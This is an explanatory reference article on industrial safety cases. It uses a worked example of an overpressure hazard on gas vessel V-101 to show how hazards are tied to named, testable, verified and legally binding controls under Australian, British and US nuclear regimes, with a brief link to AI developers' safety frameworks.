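# Safety Cases and AI Safety Frameworks: Checking That Each Identified Hazard Has a Recorded, Binding Control

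## What it means to tie a hazard to a control

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and chemical works write safety cases for their regulators, and some AI developers have begun to adopt the method. Each case rests on a list of hazards, which are situations or properties that could cause harm. Listing hazards does not by itself protect anyone, so each one must be tied to a specific control that somebody is required to keep working.

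Consider a steel vessel that holds gas under pressure. If the pressure climbs past what the steel can bear, the vessel may burst. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, lists the usual causes, among them a fire outside the vessel, a mistake in operation and a failed utility supply. An operator could enter this hazard in a safety case in either of two ways:

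> Overpressure of gas vessel V-101. Risk managed by appropriate procedures.

> The hazard is overpressure of gas vessel V-101, which has a maximum working pressure of 10 bar. The control is relief valve RV-101, set to open at 10 bar. The valve is bench-tested every 24 months and must open between 9.7 and 10.3 bar. It passed its last test in March 2026. If the valve fails a test, or a test is overdue, the shift manager shuts the vessel down until a working valve is in place.

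A relief valve opens by itself at a set pressure and lets gas out to a safe place. Neither entry comes from a real site, but the figures in the second follow industry guidance. *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2019), from an IChemE Safety Centre working group with members from BP, Rio Tinto and other companies, puts the opening pressure no higher than the equipment's maximum allowable working pressure and gives 12 to 60 months as the typical interval between tests for pressure vessels. A valve passes if it opens cleanly within 3% of its set pressure. If it opens only above 110%, or 11 bar for this vessel, the group classes it as "failed to danger". The group puts a valve with a lapsed certificate in the same class, even though it might open properly.

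British law imposes a similar duty to shut down. Under *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* (2000), nobody may run a pressure system without first establishing its safe operating limits and obtaining a written scheme for the periodic examination of all its protective devices. An examiner who finds a defect sets a repair date, after which the user may not operate the system until the repair is complete. If the examiner sees imminent danger, the user must stop at once. HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* adds that examiners employed by the company itself need to be independent of its operating side and have enough authority to stop the equipment from being used.

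Even if the first entry is true, and the site has excellent procedures and a well-kept valve, a reader cannot learn from it which procedure matters, what a fitter would test, whether the protection works today, or who has to act if it doesn't work. With the second entry, an inspector can walk to the valve, read its tag and ask for the certificate.

### Controls, major accidents and ALARP

The relief valve is a control measure, or control, meaning any equipment, procedure, system or human action that prevents a hazardous event or limits its harm. A procedure can be a control, provided that someone specifies which procedure. Sometimes there is a better option than a valve. In its guidance on relief systems, HSE tells designers to ask first whether they could eliminate the overpressure hazard by changing the plant, reduce it by keeping a smaller inventory, or build the equipment to withstand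 the highest feasible pressure.

Safety cases concentrate on hazards that could lead to a major accident, meaning an event that could kill several people or do comparable damage. The legal definition varies by jurisdiction. Australian offshore law uses the term "major accident event" for one with the potential to cause multiple fatalities at or near a facility, according to *The safety case in context* (2022), guidance from the offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA. British offshore law is broader. Its 2015 definition, discussed in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), covers a fire or explosion with a significant potential for death or serious injury and sets no minimum number of victims. Whether a burst gas vessel counts can therefore depend on the jurisdiction and on how many people work nearby.

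Controls rarely remove a risk entirely, so an operator needs a rule for when to stop adding them. The usual British and Australian rule is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which the operator keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The word "grossly" favours safety, because the operator must adopt even a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit. NOPSEMA states the rule more loosely, with the operator stopping when the cost or difficulty of a further measure outweighs its benefit. For the gas vessel, the operator might compare the relief valve alone with the valve plus an automatic trip that cuts off the supply at high pressure. The operator can make that comparison only if the existing control is specific, because nobody can work out how much a trip would add to "appropriate procedures".

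### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date their formal introduction to 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The idea reached chemical sites through the European Seveso directives, named after an Italian town contaminated by dioxin in 1976. Britain had regulations on major industrial hazards from 1984, but a later directive required it to replace them, as Evans explains in *The Assessment of Technical Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replaced them in 1999.

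Under COMAH, the document is called a "safety report". In it, the operator must demonstrate that the major accident hazards "have been identified" and that it has taken "the necessary measures" against them. In *Joining up the dots*, Woodford-Phillips and Beedle (2019), two consultants with long experience of such reports, reduce this duty to three questions: what could go wrong, what systems are in place to prevent it, and is there information to assess whether those systems work? In their experience, operators seldom connect the answers, even though the regulations are mature.

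Offshore, the change came after a disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers tried to start a spare pump for condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon. They did not know that a relief valve was missing from the pump's delivery pipe and that the blank metal plate in its place did not seal. Condensate escaped and exploded, and the blast started a large oil fire. The disaster killed 167 people (165 from the platform and two rescuers), according to Pape (1992) in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*.

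In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of the disaster, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, said the workers at the pump lacked the crucial fact because of poor communication at the shift handover and a deficient permit-to-work procedure. Permits to work are written authorisations that should tell everyone which equipment is out of service. His inquiry had found the permit system "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner". Nine months before the disaster, a rigger had died in an accident involving the same two weaknesses. The company investigated, but its report did not cover the quality of handovers, and the actions that followed had no lasting effect.

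Occidental had already documented the hazard that turned an explosion into the loss of the platform. Within an hour and a half, the fire ruptured several gas risers, the large pipes that carried high-pressure gas through the structure. Consultants had advised in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight and that the pipelines would take hours to depressurise. Two internal reports, from 1987 and 1988, reached similar conclusions. Management nevertheless rejected seabed isolation valves and structural fireproofing as impractical. It relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system, and the first explosion made both useless. Cullen criticised management for settling for a qualitative opinion, without assessing the hazards systematically or putting adequate controls in place.

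His report appeared on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them that day. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, shows that the central recommendation was for operators to assess each installation formally and present the result to the regulator as a safety case. A new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's later evaluation of them.

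Thompson and Taylor quote Cullen's recommendation that the operator should show that it has identified the potential major hazards and provided "appropriate controls". The bad entry for the gas vessel also uses the word "appropriate". Cullen uses it to set a goal and lets the operator choose how to meet it, which suits a regime that covers very different installations. An operator who answers the regulator with the same word repeats the goal without saying how it will be met.

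### The four questions

A reader can test any entry in a safety case with four questions. They are this reference's summary of what the regimes require, not any regulator's exact wording.

| Question | Defect that a "no" reveals | A counterpart in the regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the operator named a specific control? | An uncontrolled hazard | Cullen's call for appropriate controls, which Thompson and Taylor quote |
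| Has the operator stated the performance that the control must reach? | An untestable control | The performance standards that NOPSEMA expects for each facility's controls |
| Has the operator recorded the control's present status? | An unverified control | The third question of Woodford-Phillips and Beedle, on whether the systems work |
| Is the control binding, with a stated consequence if the operator drops it? | An optional control | The ban on operation after a missed repair date in *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* |

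The people who work around an uncontrolled hazard often know it well. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open. Other ships in the fleet had done the same, and their captains had asked for indicator lights to show whether the doors were open. Cullen recounted that head office ridiculed the requests. After the sinking, the company fitted the lights to its remaining ships within a few days.

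The second defect is harder to spot, because the record contains a control, which may be real. Piper Alpha had shutdown valves and a deluge system. A performance standard, which states how well a control must perform, could have required both to keep working after an explosion. An engineer checking them against that standard might have found the weakness on a drawing. For the gas vessel, the figures of 9.7 and 10.3 bar are the performance standard, and without them a test of the valve would have no pass mark.

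A control's actual performance can also come to differ from its documented performance, so its status needs an entry in the hazard log, the maintained record of each hazard and its controls. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the backup high-level switch was inoperable. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded. A list of controls would have looked complete, because both devices existed. Cullen noted that the gauge had stuck before without an adequate response, and that people on the site did not properly understand the switch.

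An optional control can lapse when someone finds it inconvenient or when no one is responsible for maintaining it. After earlier fires on the London Underground, investigators had proposed better cleaning beneath the escalators and replacing wood with metal. According to Cullen, no one "owned" the proposals, and London Underground did not carry them out before the fatal fire at King's Cross station in 1987. Equipment can be optional too. On the day the Piper Alpha report came out, the opposition politician Frank Dobson told the House of Commons that the platform's automatic fire pumps had been on manual control on the night of the disaster.

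A hazard is tied to a control only if all four answers are yes, because each answer depends on the others. An engineer cannot set a pass mark for a control that nobody has named, or report its status against a standard that nobody has written. A duty to maintain "appropriate procedures" therefore commits the operator to nothing in particular. The earlier answers also depend on the later ones. A valve with a name, a set pressure and a strict shutdown rule still leaves the vessel exposed if it has seized and nobody has tested it.

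A second control, such as the automatic trip, can still cover the hazard. It needs its own four "yes" answers, and whatever disables the first control must not also disable the second. Piper Alpha's shutdown valves and deluge system were not independent in this way.

Four "yes" answers do not prove that the vessel is safe. The valve may be too small for the flow that a fire would produce, or the team that drew up the list may have missed a hazard. Checking for such problems takes expert judgement and a lot of documentation. For overpressure protection alone, Thompson and Taylor list a dozen things a specialist might want to see, from the orifice calculation for each relief valve to the temperature drop when it opens. They also complain that such demands have lengthened some safety cases to between 800 and 1,000 pages, which few offshore workers will read, and they would rather point specialists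 to a database. Their complaint is fair, but it concerns the supporting evidence. The second entry for the gas vessel takes a few lines and could refer to the calculations without reproducing them.

Developers of the most capable AI models now publish documents that name severe risks and describe safeguards against them, and some laws refer to these documents. The four questions matter here, as they do on an oil platform, because a reader needs to know whether each safeguard is specific, testable and working, and whether the developer must keep it.

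## Writing the record, from hazard list to testable controls

Before anyone can write an entry like the second one for vessel V-101, people who know the plant find the hazards and trace how each could turn into an accident. They choose controls, decide which are critical, and give each critical one a performance standard, a test and an owner. The results go into the hazard log. Much of this procedure comes from guidance that NOPSEMA, the Australian offshore regulator, issued in October 2025. NOPSEMA writes "must" for a legal requirement and "should" or "may" for advice, and most of the guidance is advice.

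### Finding the hazards

The work usually starts with a workshop. In a hazard identification study (HAZID), a group goes through the facility area by area, using guide words such as "overpressure", "corrosion" and "leak" to prompt ideas. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025) rates guide words as good at finding hazards that could lead to a major accident, but less detailed than a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A HAZOP team takes one section of the process at a time, states how the designers meant it to work and asks how it could deviate. The designers of V-101 meant gas to leave the vessel as fast as it enters. One deviation is no flow through the outlet, perhaps because someone left a valve shut, and the consequence is rising pressure.

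HAZOP suits process upsets better than mechanical failures, ship collisions or dropped objects, and a team that works section by section can miss hazards that arise between sections. The team can find more of these interactions by asking "what if" questions, such as what happens if a shutdown valve fails to close, but this gives less detail. Operators may therefore need several methods. NOPSEMA suggests keeping checklists for a final check, because they discourage people from thinking of anything not on the list.

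Australian operators must also show that the workforce took an effective part in developing the safety case. NOPSEMA wants teams to weigh each contribution by the person's knowledge of the work, regardless of seniority, and warns against letting one person or group dominate a workshop.

A team can identify a hazard but describe it so vaguely that it is hard to choose a control. NOPSEMA gives the example of an entry that lists "corrosion" as the cause of a leak. The team may need to record where the corrosion could occur, under what conditions and how fast. It should also look for the underlying cause, which might be the wrong steel, a change in operating conditions or missed inspections, because each of these calls for a different control.

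NOPSEMA also advises against dropping a hazard because it seems very unlikely, since a low estimate often assumes that the existing controls work well. Once the hazard is off the list, nobody may realise how much those controls matter, and their maintenance can slip. An engine-room fire on a ship, for example, remains a potential major accident however good the fire protection is. If a team does rule a hazard out, it should record why.

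### From causes to controls

The next step is to work out which control acts on which cause. Many teams draw a bow-tie diagram, with the hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For V-101, the event is the vessel bursting. Controls that prevent the burst, such as the relief valve, go on the lines from the causes. Controls that limit the harm afterwards, such as gas detectors and an emergency plan, go on the lines to the consequences.

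It matters which line of the log a control is on. An automatic trip that cuts off the gas supply protects V-101 against a blocked outlet, but gives little protection against an external fire, which would keep heating the gas already inside. If the log lists the trip only under "overpressure", a reader may assume it protects against both. NOPSEMA accepts other formats, including a hazard register, as long as they show these links clearly. It also suggests numbering every hazard and control so that readers can follow them from one document to another.

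The team chooses controls by working down a hierarchy. NOPSEMA's *Control measures and performance standards* (2025) gives the usual order as elimination, substitution, prevention, reduction and mitigation. Eliminating a hazard comes first because it does not depend on people staying alert. Workers get tired, make mistakes and come under pressure to keep production going, so NOPSEMA treats procedures and protective clothing as supplements to other controls.

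A hazard that appears to have been eliminated still needs checking. NOPSEMA describes a vessel whose feed pump cannot deliver enough pressure to burst it. An operator could still overfill the vessel, and the contents could then expand on a hot day. Protection against this depends heavily on a single level indicator and an operator who might be distracted. NOPSEMA's solution is a trip that stops the pump when the level is too high.

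Some controls deserve more attention than others. *Identification of major accident events, control measures and performance standards* (2024), guidance from the state safety regulator WorkSafe Western Australia, classes a control as a safety-critical element if (1) its failure would cause a major accident or contribute significantly to one, or (2) the control would contribute significantly to preventing or controlling one. Under state law, a safety-critical element can be a procedure or a person as well as a piece of equipment. The steel shell of V-101 meets the first condition, and its relief valve meets the second.

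The team also has to decide how finely to divide a system. "Emergency shutdown" may be listed as one safety-critical element, but it includes sensors, alarms, software and valves. WorkSafe Western Australia advises setting requirements at whichever level is critical to controlling the accident and linking each component to its item in the maintenance system. Otherwise, a fitter could complete every scheduled maintenance job while a critical valve is missing from the schedule.

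### What a performance standard contains

Each control for a major accident then needs a performance standard. NOPSEMA suggests starting with the control's aim. A gas detection system, for example, might have to detect any gas, or only gas above the lowest concentration that can burn. The operator then considers six aspects, although not every control needs a requirement for each.

| Aspect | What the operator states | NOPSEMA's example |
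|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What the control must do | A firewater system's quantity of water, delivery rate per square metre and response time |
| Availability | The share of time for which the control is able to work | A firewater pump that is ready for 8,585 hours a year has 98% availability |
| Reliability | How likely the control is to keep working correctly for a given period | Quicker repair of a recurrent fault improves availability but not reliability |
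| Survivability | Whether the control will still work after a fire or explosion | A temporary refuge must keep its integrity for one hour |
| Dependency | Which other systems the control relies on | One failure that disables several controls means that they are not independent |
| Compatibility | How the control interacts with other controls and the rest of the facility | New cables may follow a different colour scheme from the old ones |

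Survivability is the aspect on which Piper Alpha's shutdown valves and water-spray system failed.

An operator that cites an industry code still needs figures to test against. NOPSEMA gives the example of a floating production vessel with a process system designed to API 521, an American standard for relieving pressure. Its operator worked out what the code meant for that vessel and set a target of reducing the pressure to 6.5 bar within 12 minutes. The control system can log the pressure over time, so an engineer can compare the result with the target.

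NOPSEMA gives the example of testing a subsea isolation valve, which can shut off a pipeline at the seabed. Every three months, the crew closes the valve and records how long it takes. They also monitor the build-up of pressure to calculate the leak rate. The performance standard must state the longest acceptable closure time and the highest acceptable leak rate, but NOPSEMA lets the operator choose these limits. The crew needs both measurements because a valve can close on time and still let gas through.

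Procedures need standards too. For a permit-to-work system, the operator can require that the right person issues each permit, an authorised person supervises the work and everyone involved has had training. Reliability is then the consistency with which the workforce follows the system, which auditors can measure. If an audit finds a failure, the operator should consider auditing more often.

WorkSafe Western Australia offers a template for recording all this, with spaces for the owner, the next revision date and the source of each figure. The template pairs each requirement with the inspection, test or drill that checks it. Unresolved issues go in a separate list, each with the name of the person who must resolve it.

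### When a control misses its standard

The operator should decide how to respond to a control's failure before it happens. According to NOPSEMA, the response could range from adding an alternative control to shutting down all or part of the facility until the original control meets its standard again. If the safety case already contains the response, the operator does not have to revise the case for every deviation or ask for consent to work outside it. NOPSEMA reserves such consents for emergencies that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A written response also means a shift manager does not have to improvise one while production is held up, and it is legally binding where the operator has a duty to follow its safety case.

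Equipment can fail suddenly, as when an emergency generator won't start, or gradually, as when marine growth on a filter reduces its performance. To detect gradual failure, someone has to compare each test result with earlier ones. A backup power supply can also become inadequate without any fault, because the operator has added more emergency equipment than it can run. When equipment misses its standard, NOPSEMA expects the operator to review its maintenance and perhaps test it more often.

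NOPSEMA's guidance ends with twelve common weaknesses. Several concern the choice of controls. Operators consider a single control instead of a range, or concentrate on limiting fires and explosions and neglect measures to prevent them. Some assume that an industry code suits their facility, or apply shipping rules to platforms and drilling units without checking that the rules fit. Other weaknesses are in the documentation. Controls are not linked to a performance standard, there is no record of what was actually built, and performance standards omit the source of their figures or the other systems a control relies on.

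The remaining weaknesses appear when someone tries to use the standard. It may have no measurable parameters, not account for ageing equipment, or go unreviewed as conditions in the wells and the process change. It may also not specify what happens if the control fails to meet it. NOPSEMA does not report how often its inspectors find each weakness. Under the four questions, a control can't be tested if its standard has no measurable parameters, and it is optional if the standard sets no response to failure.

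### Keeping the hazard log

The hazard log records these decisions in one place. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes a structure for military equipment that also suits a process plant. Each hazard has a unique reference, a description, the accident it could lead to, an estimated probability and a note of any further action needed. If the team decides to take no action, it records the reason. Accidents are listed in a separate part of the log, because one hazard can lead to several accidents and one control can act on several hazards. A journal records the history of the entries. One administrator edits the log, and everyone else has read-only access.

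The ministry assigns an owner to each control, not to each hazard, because a hazard usually has several kinds of control and no single person can look after them all. A contractor might own a design change, a training authority might own a course for maintenance staff, and the equipment's users might own an operating procedure.

An entry stays open until someone confirms that every agreed action is complete. Until then, any argument that the risk is ALARP is provisional. The hazard may remain after its entry is closed, so the operator still has to maintain the controls. Equipment should not normally go into use until its risks have been formally declared ALARP, though the ministry allows exceptions under strict guidelines. People can ignore the warning that open entries provide, as they did with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

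The administrator never deletes an entry. If a hazard turns out to be irrelevant, the administrator closes the entry with a label such as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and records why. Someone who later modifies the equipment can then check whether the old reasoning still holds.

Reports from the log must also distinguish controls already in place from those the team is only planning or considering. Each control's recorded status needs checking on site. NOPSEMA recommends appointing someone to confirm that each control exists and matches its description. These checks often find that someone has modified a control without updating the documents.

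### Putting numbers on one hazard

Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether the controls are sufficient. They multiply the frequency of a cause by each independent control's probability of failing when needed. The figures for V-101 below are illustrative.

Suppose that a blocked outlet occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm tells an operator to stop the gas supply, and this fails 1 time in 10. If the pressure keeps rising, an automatic trip closes a supply valve, which fails 1 time in 100. The relief valve is the last control, and it also fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of a burst from this cause is:

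0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million a year.

Nobody could verify such a low frequency by watching one vessel, but the calculation is useful because it shows how much the result depends on each control. It can also produce a performance standard. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a similar vessel at a company that wants no more than one fatal burst in a million years. Without a trip, the vessel's two causes of overpressure, a failed level controller and an operator's mistake during start-up, would together lead to about 120 fatal bursts in a million years. The trip therefore has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 120, so it may fail at most 0.83% of the times it is needed.

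The multiplication is valid only if the controls fail independently. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, says that each layer must be independent, effective and auditable. An alarm is effective only if the operator detects the problem, works out what to do and does it, but many claims cover only detection. HSE also does not credit the operator's response if it relies on the control system's own sensor, if the operator acts through a device that belongs to another layer, or if other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

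Now suppose that the alarm and trip on V-101 share a pressure sensor. If it sticks at a normal reading, the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act. The alarm then earns no credit, and the calculation becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The estimate is ten times worse, although the plant still has all three controls. Something similar happened in the Buncefield accident. When the tank's gauge stuck, it effectively disabled the alarm levels that relied on its signals, according to an analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The gauge had stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time how long the tank took to fill.

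Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. NOPSEMA points out that two level sensors of the same type may fail in the same way. One technician may miscalibrate every safety system, or one power failure may disable both the control and shutdown systems.

Giving the alarm no credit is cautious and can overstate the risk. Suppose that half of the trip's failures come from the shared sensor and half from its valve. When only the valve fails, the alarm still sounds, and the operator might stop the gas by another route. The probability that both alarm and trip fail is then 0.005 + (0.005 × 0.1) = 0.0055, which gives 5.5 bursts in a million years. Beedle objects to such strictness and argues that "reasonable independence" should sometimes be enough. He also estimates that, once the risk of a fatal event is down to 1 in 100,000 a year, the operator can justify spending only about £4,000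 more to prevent a single death. On that estimate, a second sensor for V-101 may not be worth its cost, although the case for it is stronger if a burst could kill several people. The operator has to settle this in the ALARP argument, with evidence for any credit it claims.

### What a missed test does to the figures

The 1 in 100 for the trip also depends on testing. A trip spends most of its life waiting, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. Chambers gives the standard approximation:

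probability of failure ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If the trip develops a dangerous hidden fault 0.02 times a year and technicians test it yearly, the result is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01.

If nobody tests the trip for five years, its average chance of having failed is 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.05. With a separate sensor for the alarm, the average frequency of a burst over those years rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in a million a year. With a shared sensor, it would be 50 in a million. By the end of the fifth year, the trip has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of having failed already. The figure in the safety case is no longer true, even though the equipment and the safety case look the same.

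The formula assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault and that technicians repair each one. A technician who sends a false high-pressure signal to the trip but does not let the supply valve close has tested only part of the trip. NOPSEMA therefore wants tests to include the final element, here the valve, where practicable. The operator's response to the alarm has no equivalent formula. Chambers notes that it is hard to establish whether operators stay as dependable as originally estimated, so the log needs drills and records to support the 1 in 10 estimate.

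### The finished entry

Suppose the team decides to give the alarm its own sensor. The log entry for a blocked outlet then has two parts, one for the hazard and one for its controls. An external fire needs a separate entry, because the alarm and trip would do little against it.

| Field | Entry H-14 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Overpressure of gas vessel V-101, which has a maximum working pressure of 10 bar |
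| Cause | Blocked gas outlet while the supply keeps running, 0.1 times a year |
| Consequence | The vessel bursts and the gas may ignite, which could kill several people (major accident) |
| Estimated frequency | 1 in a million a year if all three controls meet their standards |
| Journal | 4 May 2026: team found that alarm and trip shared sensor PT-101. 15 June 2026: technicians fitted PT-102, of a different type, for the alarm |
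| Status | Closed on 22 June 2026 after a site check of all three controls and approval of the ALARP argument. Reopens if a control misses its standard |

| Field | C-31: alarm and operator response | C-32: automatic trip | C-33: relief valve RV-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Alarm sounds at 8.5 bar and operator stops the supply within 10 minutes; fails no more than 1 time in 10 | Supply valve closes within 10 seconds at 9.2 bar; fails no more than 1 time in 100 | Valve opens between 9.7 and 10.3 bar and can pass the full supply flow; fails no more than 1 time in 100 |
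| Relies on | Sensor PT-102, a trained operator and a separate manual valve | Sensor PT-101; supply valve closes by itself if power fails | No other control |
| Test | Sensor check and timed drill every 6 months | Full test every 12 months, including closure of the supply valve | Bench test every 24 months |
| Owner | Operations manager | Instrument engineer | Maintenance engineer |
| Present status | In place; passed 18 June 2026 | In place; passed 12 June 2026 | In place; passed March 2026 |
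| Action if it fails or a test is overdue | A second operator watches the local pressure gauge; shift manager shuts V-101 down if the fault lasts over 24 hours | Shift manager shuts V-101 down until the trip passes a full test | Shift manager shuts V-101 down until a working valve is in place |

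## How a recorded control becomes binding

Under entry H-14, the shift manager must shut down V-101 if its automatic trip fails a test. Suppose the trip fails its test on a Friday evening, production is behind schedule, and the manager keeps the vessel running until the technicians return on Monday. Even if nothing goes wrong, someone may have broken the law, depending on the country and the industry. Some regulators can enforce the accepted safety case itself. Nuclear regulators tend to single out the most important controls and give them separate legal force. In other regimes, the operator has a wider duty to manage its hazards, and its safety document is evidence of how well it has done so.

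### The safety case as an enforceable document

The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), which took effect on 12 June 2025, make the safety case enforceable offshore. Under section 2.5, the operator must identify in the safety case every hazard that could cause a major accident event, assess its likelihood and consequences, and identify the controls needed to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must also state which controls are critical to safety and which performance standards apply, and provide for inspecting, testing and maintaining the equipment.

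According to NOPSEMA's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2025), a page of answers for the industry, the list of critical controls can include people's actions, so the operator's response to the alarm on V-101 could be on it. Section 2.5 covers two of the four questions, the control's name and its required performance. It covers present status only indirectly, because the operator describes its testing programme in the safety case but can keep the results elsewhere.

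Section 2.45 makes the contents binding by prohibiting anyone from carrying out work at a facility in a way that is contrary to the safety case in force. If the safety case includes the shutdown rule for V-101, running the vessel over the weekend is an offence even though no gas escaped. The maximum fine is 100 penalty units, or a court can instead impose a civil penalty of up to 1,000 units without a criminal conviction. Both maximums are five times as high for a company. A penalty unit was worth A$330 when the regulations took effect, so a company faced up to A$165,000 for the offence or A$1.65 million as a civil penalty.

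This is a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the rule or was careless. A defendant can still plead an honest and reasonable mistake of fact. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) explains that intent is extremely difficult to prove because offshore sites are remote and complex, and several companies may share a title. It adds that the government wanted penalties too large for a well-funded operator to dismiss as a "cost of doing business".

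NOPSEMA's power to stop work is probably a stronger deterrent than the A$1.65 million penalty, which may be less than the cost of a long shutdown. NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance of a safety case after at least 30 days' notice, and operations must then stop. The Australian Government expects it to use this power only for serious or repeated breaches, or when operations have departed significantly from the safety case.

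Under section 2.46, if a significant new risk arises, or an existing one increases significantly, the affected work must stop unless the operator has provided for the risk in the safety case in force or in a submitted revision that NOPSEMA has not refused. An operator therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its safety case never mentioned the risk.

Individuals also have duties. Under section 2.48, anyone at the facility who fails to comply with a safety requirement that applies to them commits an offence and can be fined up to 50 units. The shift manager, as well as the company, could be liable for the weekend on V-101. The operator must keep a copy of the safety case where everyone at the facility can read it.

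#### When the operator loses a critical control

Under section 2.30, the operator must submit a revised safety case as soon as practicable if it has lost or removed a critical control, or will do so. NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) gives the example of an operator that permanently disables a subsea isolation valve because it is unreliable. The operator does not need to submit a revision if the control is out of service for testing, if the operator has stopped the activity directly related to the control, or if NOPSEMA agrees in writing.

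It is less clear whether temporary losses are exempt. The Australian Government describes section 2.30 as also exempting a loss that is "only temporary", and NOPSEMA says the intention is to deal with permanent losses, but the regulation itself contains no general exemption for temporary ones. If the trip on V-101 had to be removed for six weeks of repairs, a cautious operator would get NOPSEMA's agreement in writing.

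The operator must also report the damage, loss or removal of a critical control to NOPSEMA as a "dangerous occurrence". The maximum fine for not doing so is 250 penalty units, or 1,250 for a company. According to NOPSEMA's *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025), the operator must report an impairment if the control can no longer meet its performance standard and the standard does not explicitly allow for the impairment. Suppose a platform must have two working fire pumps at all times. If one fails to start in its weekly test, the operator has to report it, even though the other could supply all the water needed.

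An operator does not have to report a single failed gas detector if the performance standard explains that the system can tolerate one dangerous failure in each fire zone, but must report it if the standard does not describe this spare capacity. The wording of a performance standard therefore determines when the operator must tell the regulator about a problem, as well as how engineers test the control.

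#### For and against this design

The main advantage is that a breach is easy to identify. An inspector compares what people did with what the safety case requires. The inspector does not have to show that anyone was in danger or what a reasonable operator would have done. The rules also suit the site because the operator wrote them.

Letting operators write their own rules is also the regime's main weakness, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to write them vaguely. The regime depends on NOPSEMA rejecting vague safety cases. The parent Act provides some backup, since its wider safety duties still apply to anyone who complies with an accepted safety case.

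Britain has a similar but narrower duty offshore, under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. The duty holder, who is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a drilling rig, must ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case that may affect health or safety. HSE can enforce this duty.

The British regulations also give the duty holder a defence in an emergency if it can prove that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety, and that there was not enough time to revise the safety case. This defence would not help the company that runs V-101, because the procedure required a shutdown, which was the safer course.

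### Controls with their own legal force in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes technical specifications in the operating licence of every power reactor. Under NRC rule 10 CFR 50.36, the operator derives these specifications from the plant's very long safety analysis, so selected conclusions of that analysis become licence terms. The four main types of specification have rough equivalents in the record for V-101.

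| Type of specification | What it fixes | Rough equivalent for V-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound on an important process variable, to protect the barriers that contain radioactivity | The maximum working pressure of 10 bar |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection must act, so that the plant does not exceed a safety limit | The trip setting of 9.2 bar |
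| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can operate safely | A trip that closes the supply valve within 10 seconds |
| Surveillance requirement | The tests, calibrations and inspections that confirm the rest | A full test of the trip every 12 months |

If a reactor no longer meets a limiting condition, the operator must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow. For example, a pressurised-water reactor typically needs two separate sets of emergency cooling equipment. If one is out of service, the operator usually has 72 hours to restore it. If the operator misses that deadline, it must stop producing power and bring the reactor to hot standby within another six hours.

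The NRC uses four criteria to decide which items need a limiting condition. The criteria cover instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor's cooling boundary, starting conditions assumed in the accident analysis, the main equipment for responding to an accident, and anything else that experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant. The NRC added these criteria to the rule in 1995. By then the specifications had grown so long that minor items were distracting operators and inspectors from important ones.

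US plants that process enriched uranium into fuel follow a different rule, Subpart H of 10 CFR Part 70. The operator analyses possible accidents and must make those with high consequences "highly unlikely" and those with intermediate consequences "unlikely". Any control needed to meet these requirements, whether equipment or a human action, becomes an "item relied on for safety". The operator must keep each item available and reliable, and record every failure for NRC inspectors.

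The operator sends the NRC a summary that lists these items and identifies any that are the sole protection against a particular accident sequence. The items are binding because the regulation itself requires the operator to maintain them, even though the summary is not part of the licence. The operator can therefore replace an item with an equivalent without amending the licence.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a common set of conditions to each British nuclear site licence. Under condition 23, the operator must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and identify in it the limits and conditions that safety requires. The operator must follow these "operating rules" at all times. Under condition 27, it may not run a plant unless suitable and sufficient safety devices are properly connected and in good working order. Breaking a licence condition is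 a criminal offence. If V-101 were at a British nuclear site, running it over the weekend could breach conditions 23 and 27.

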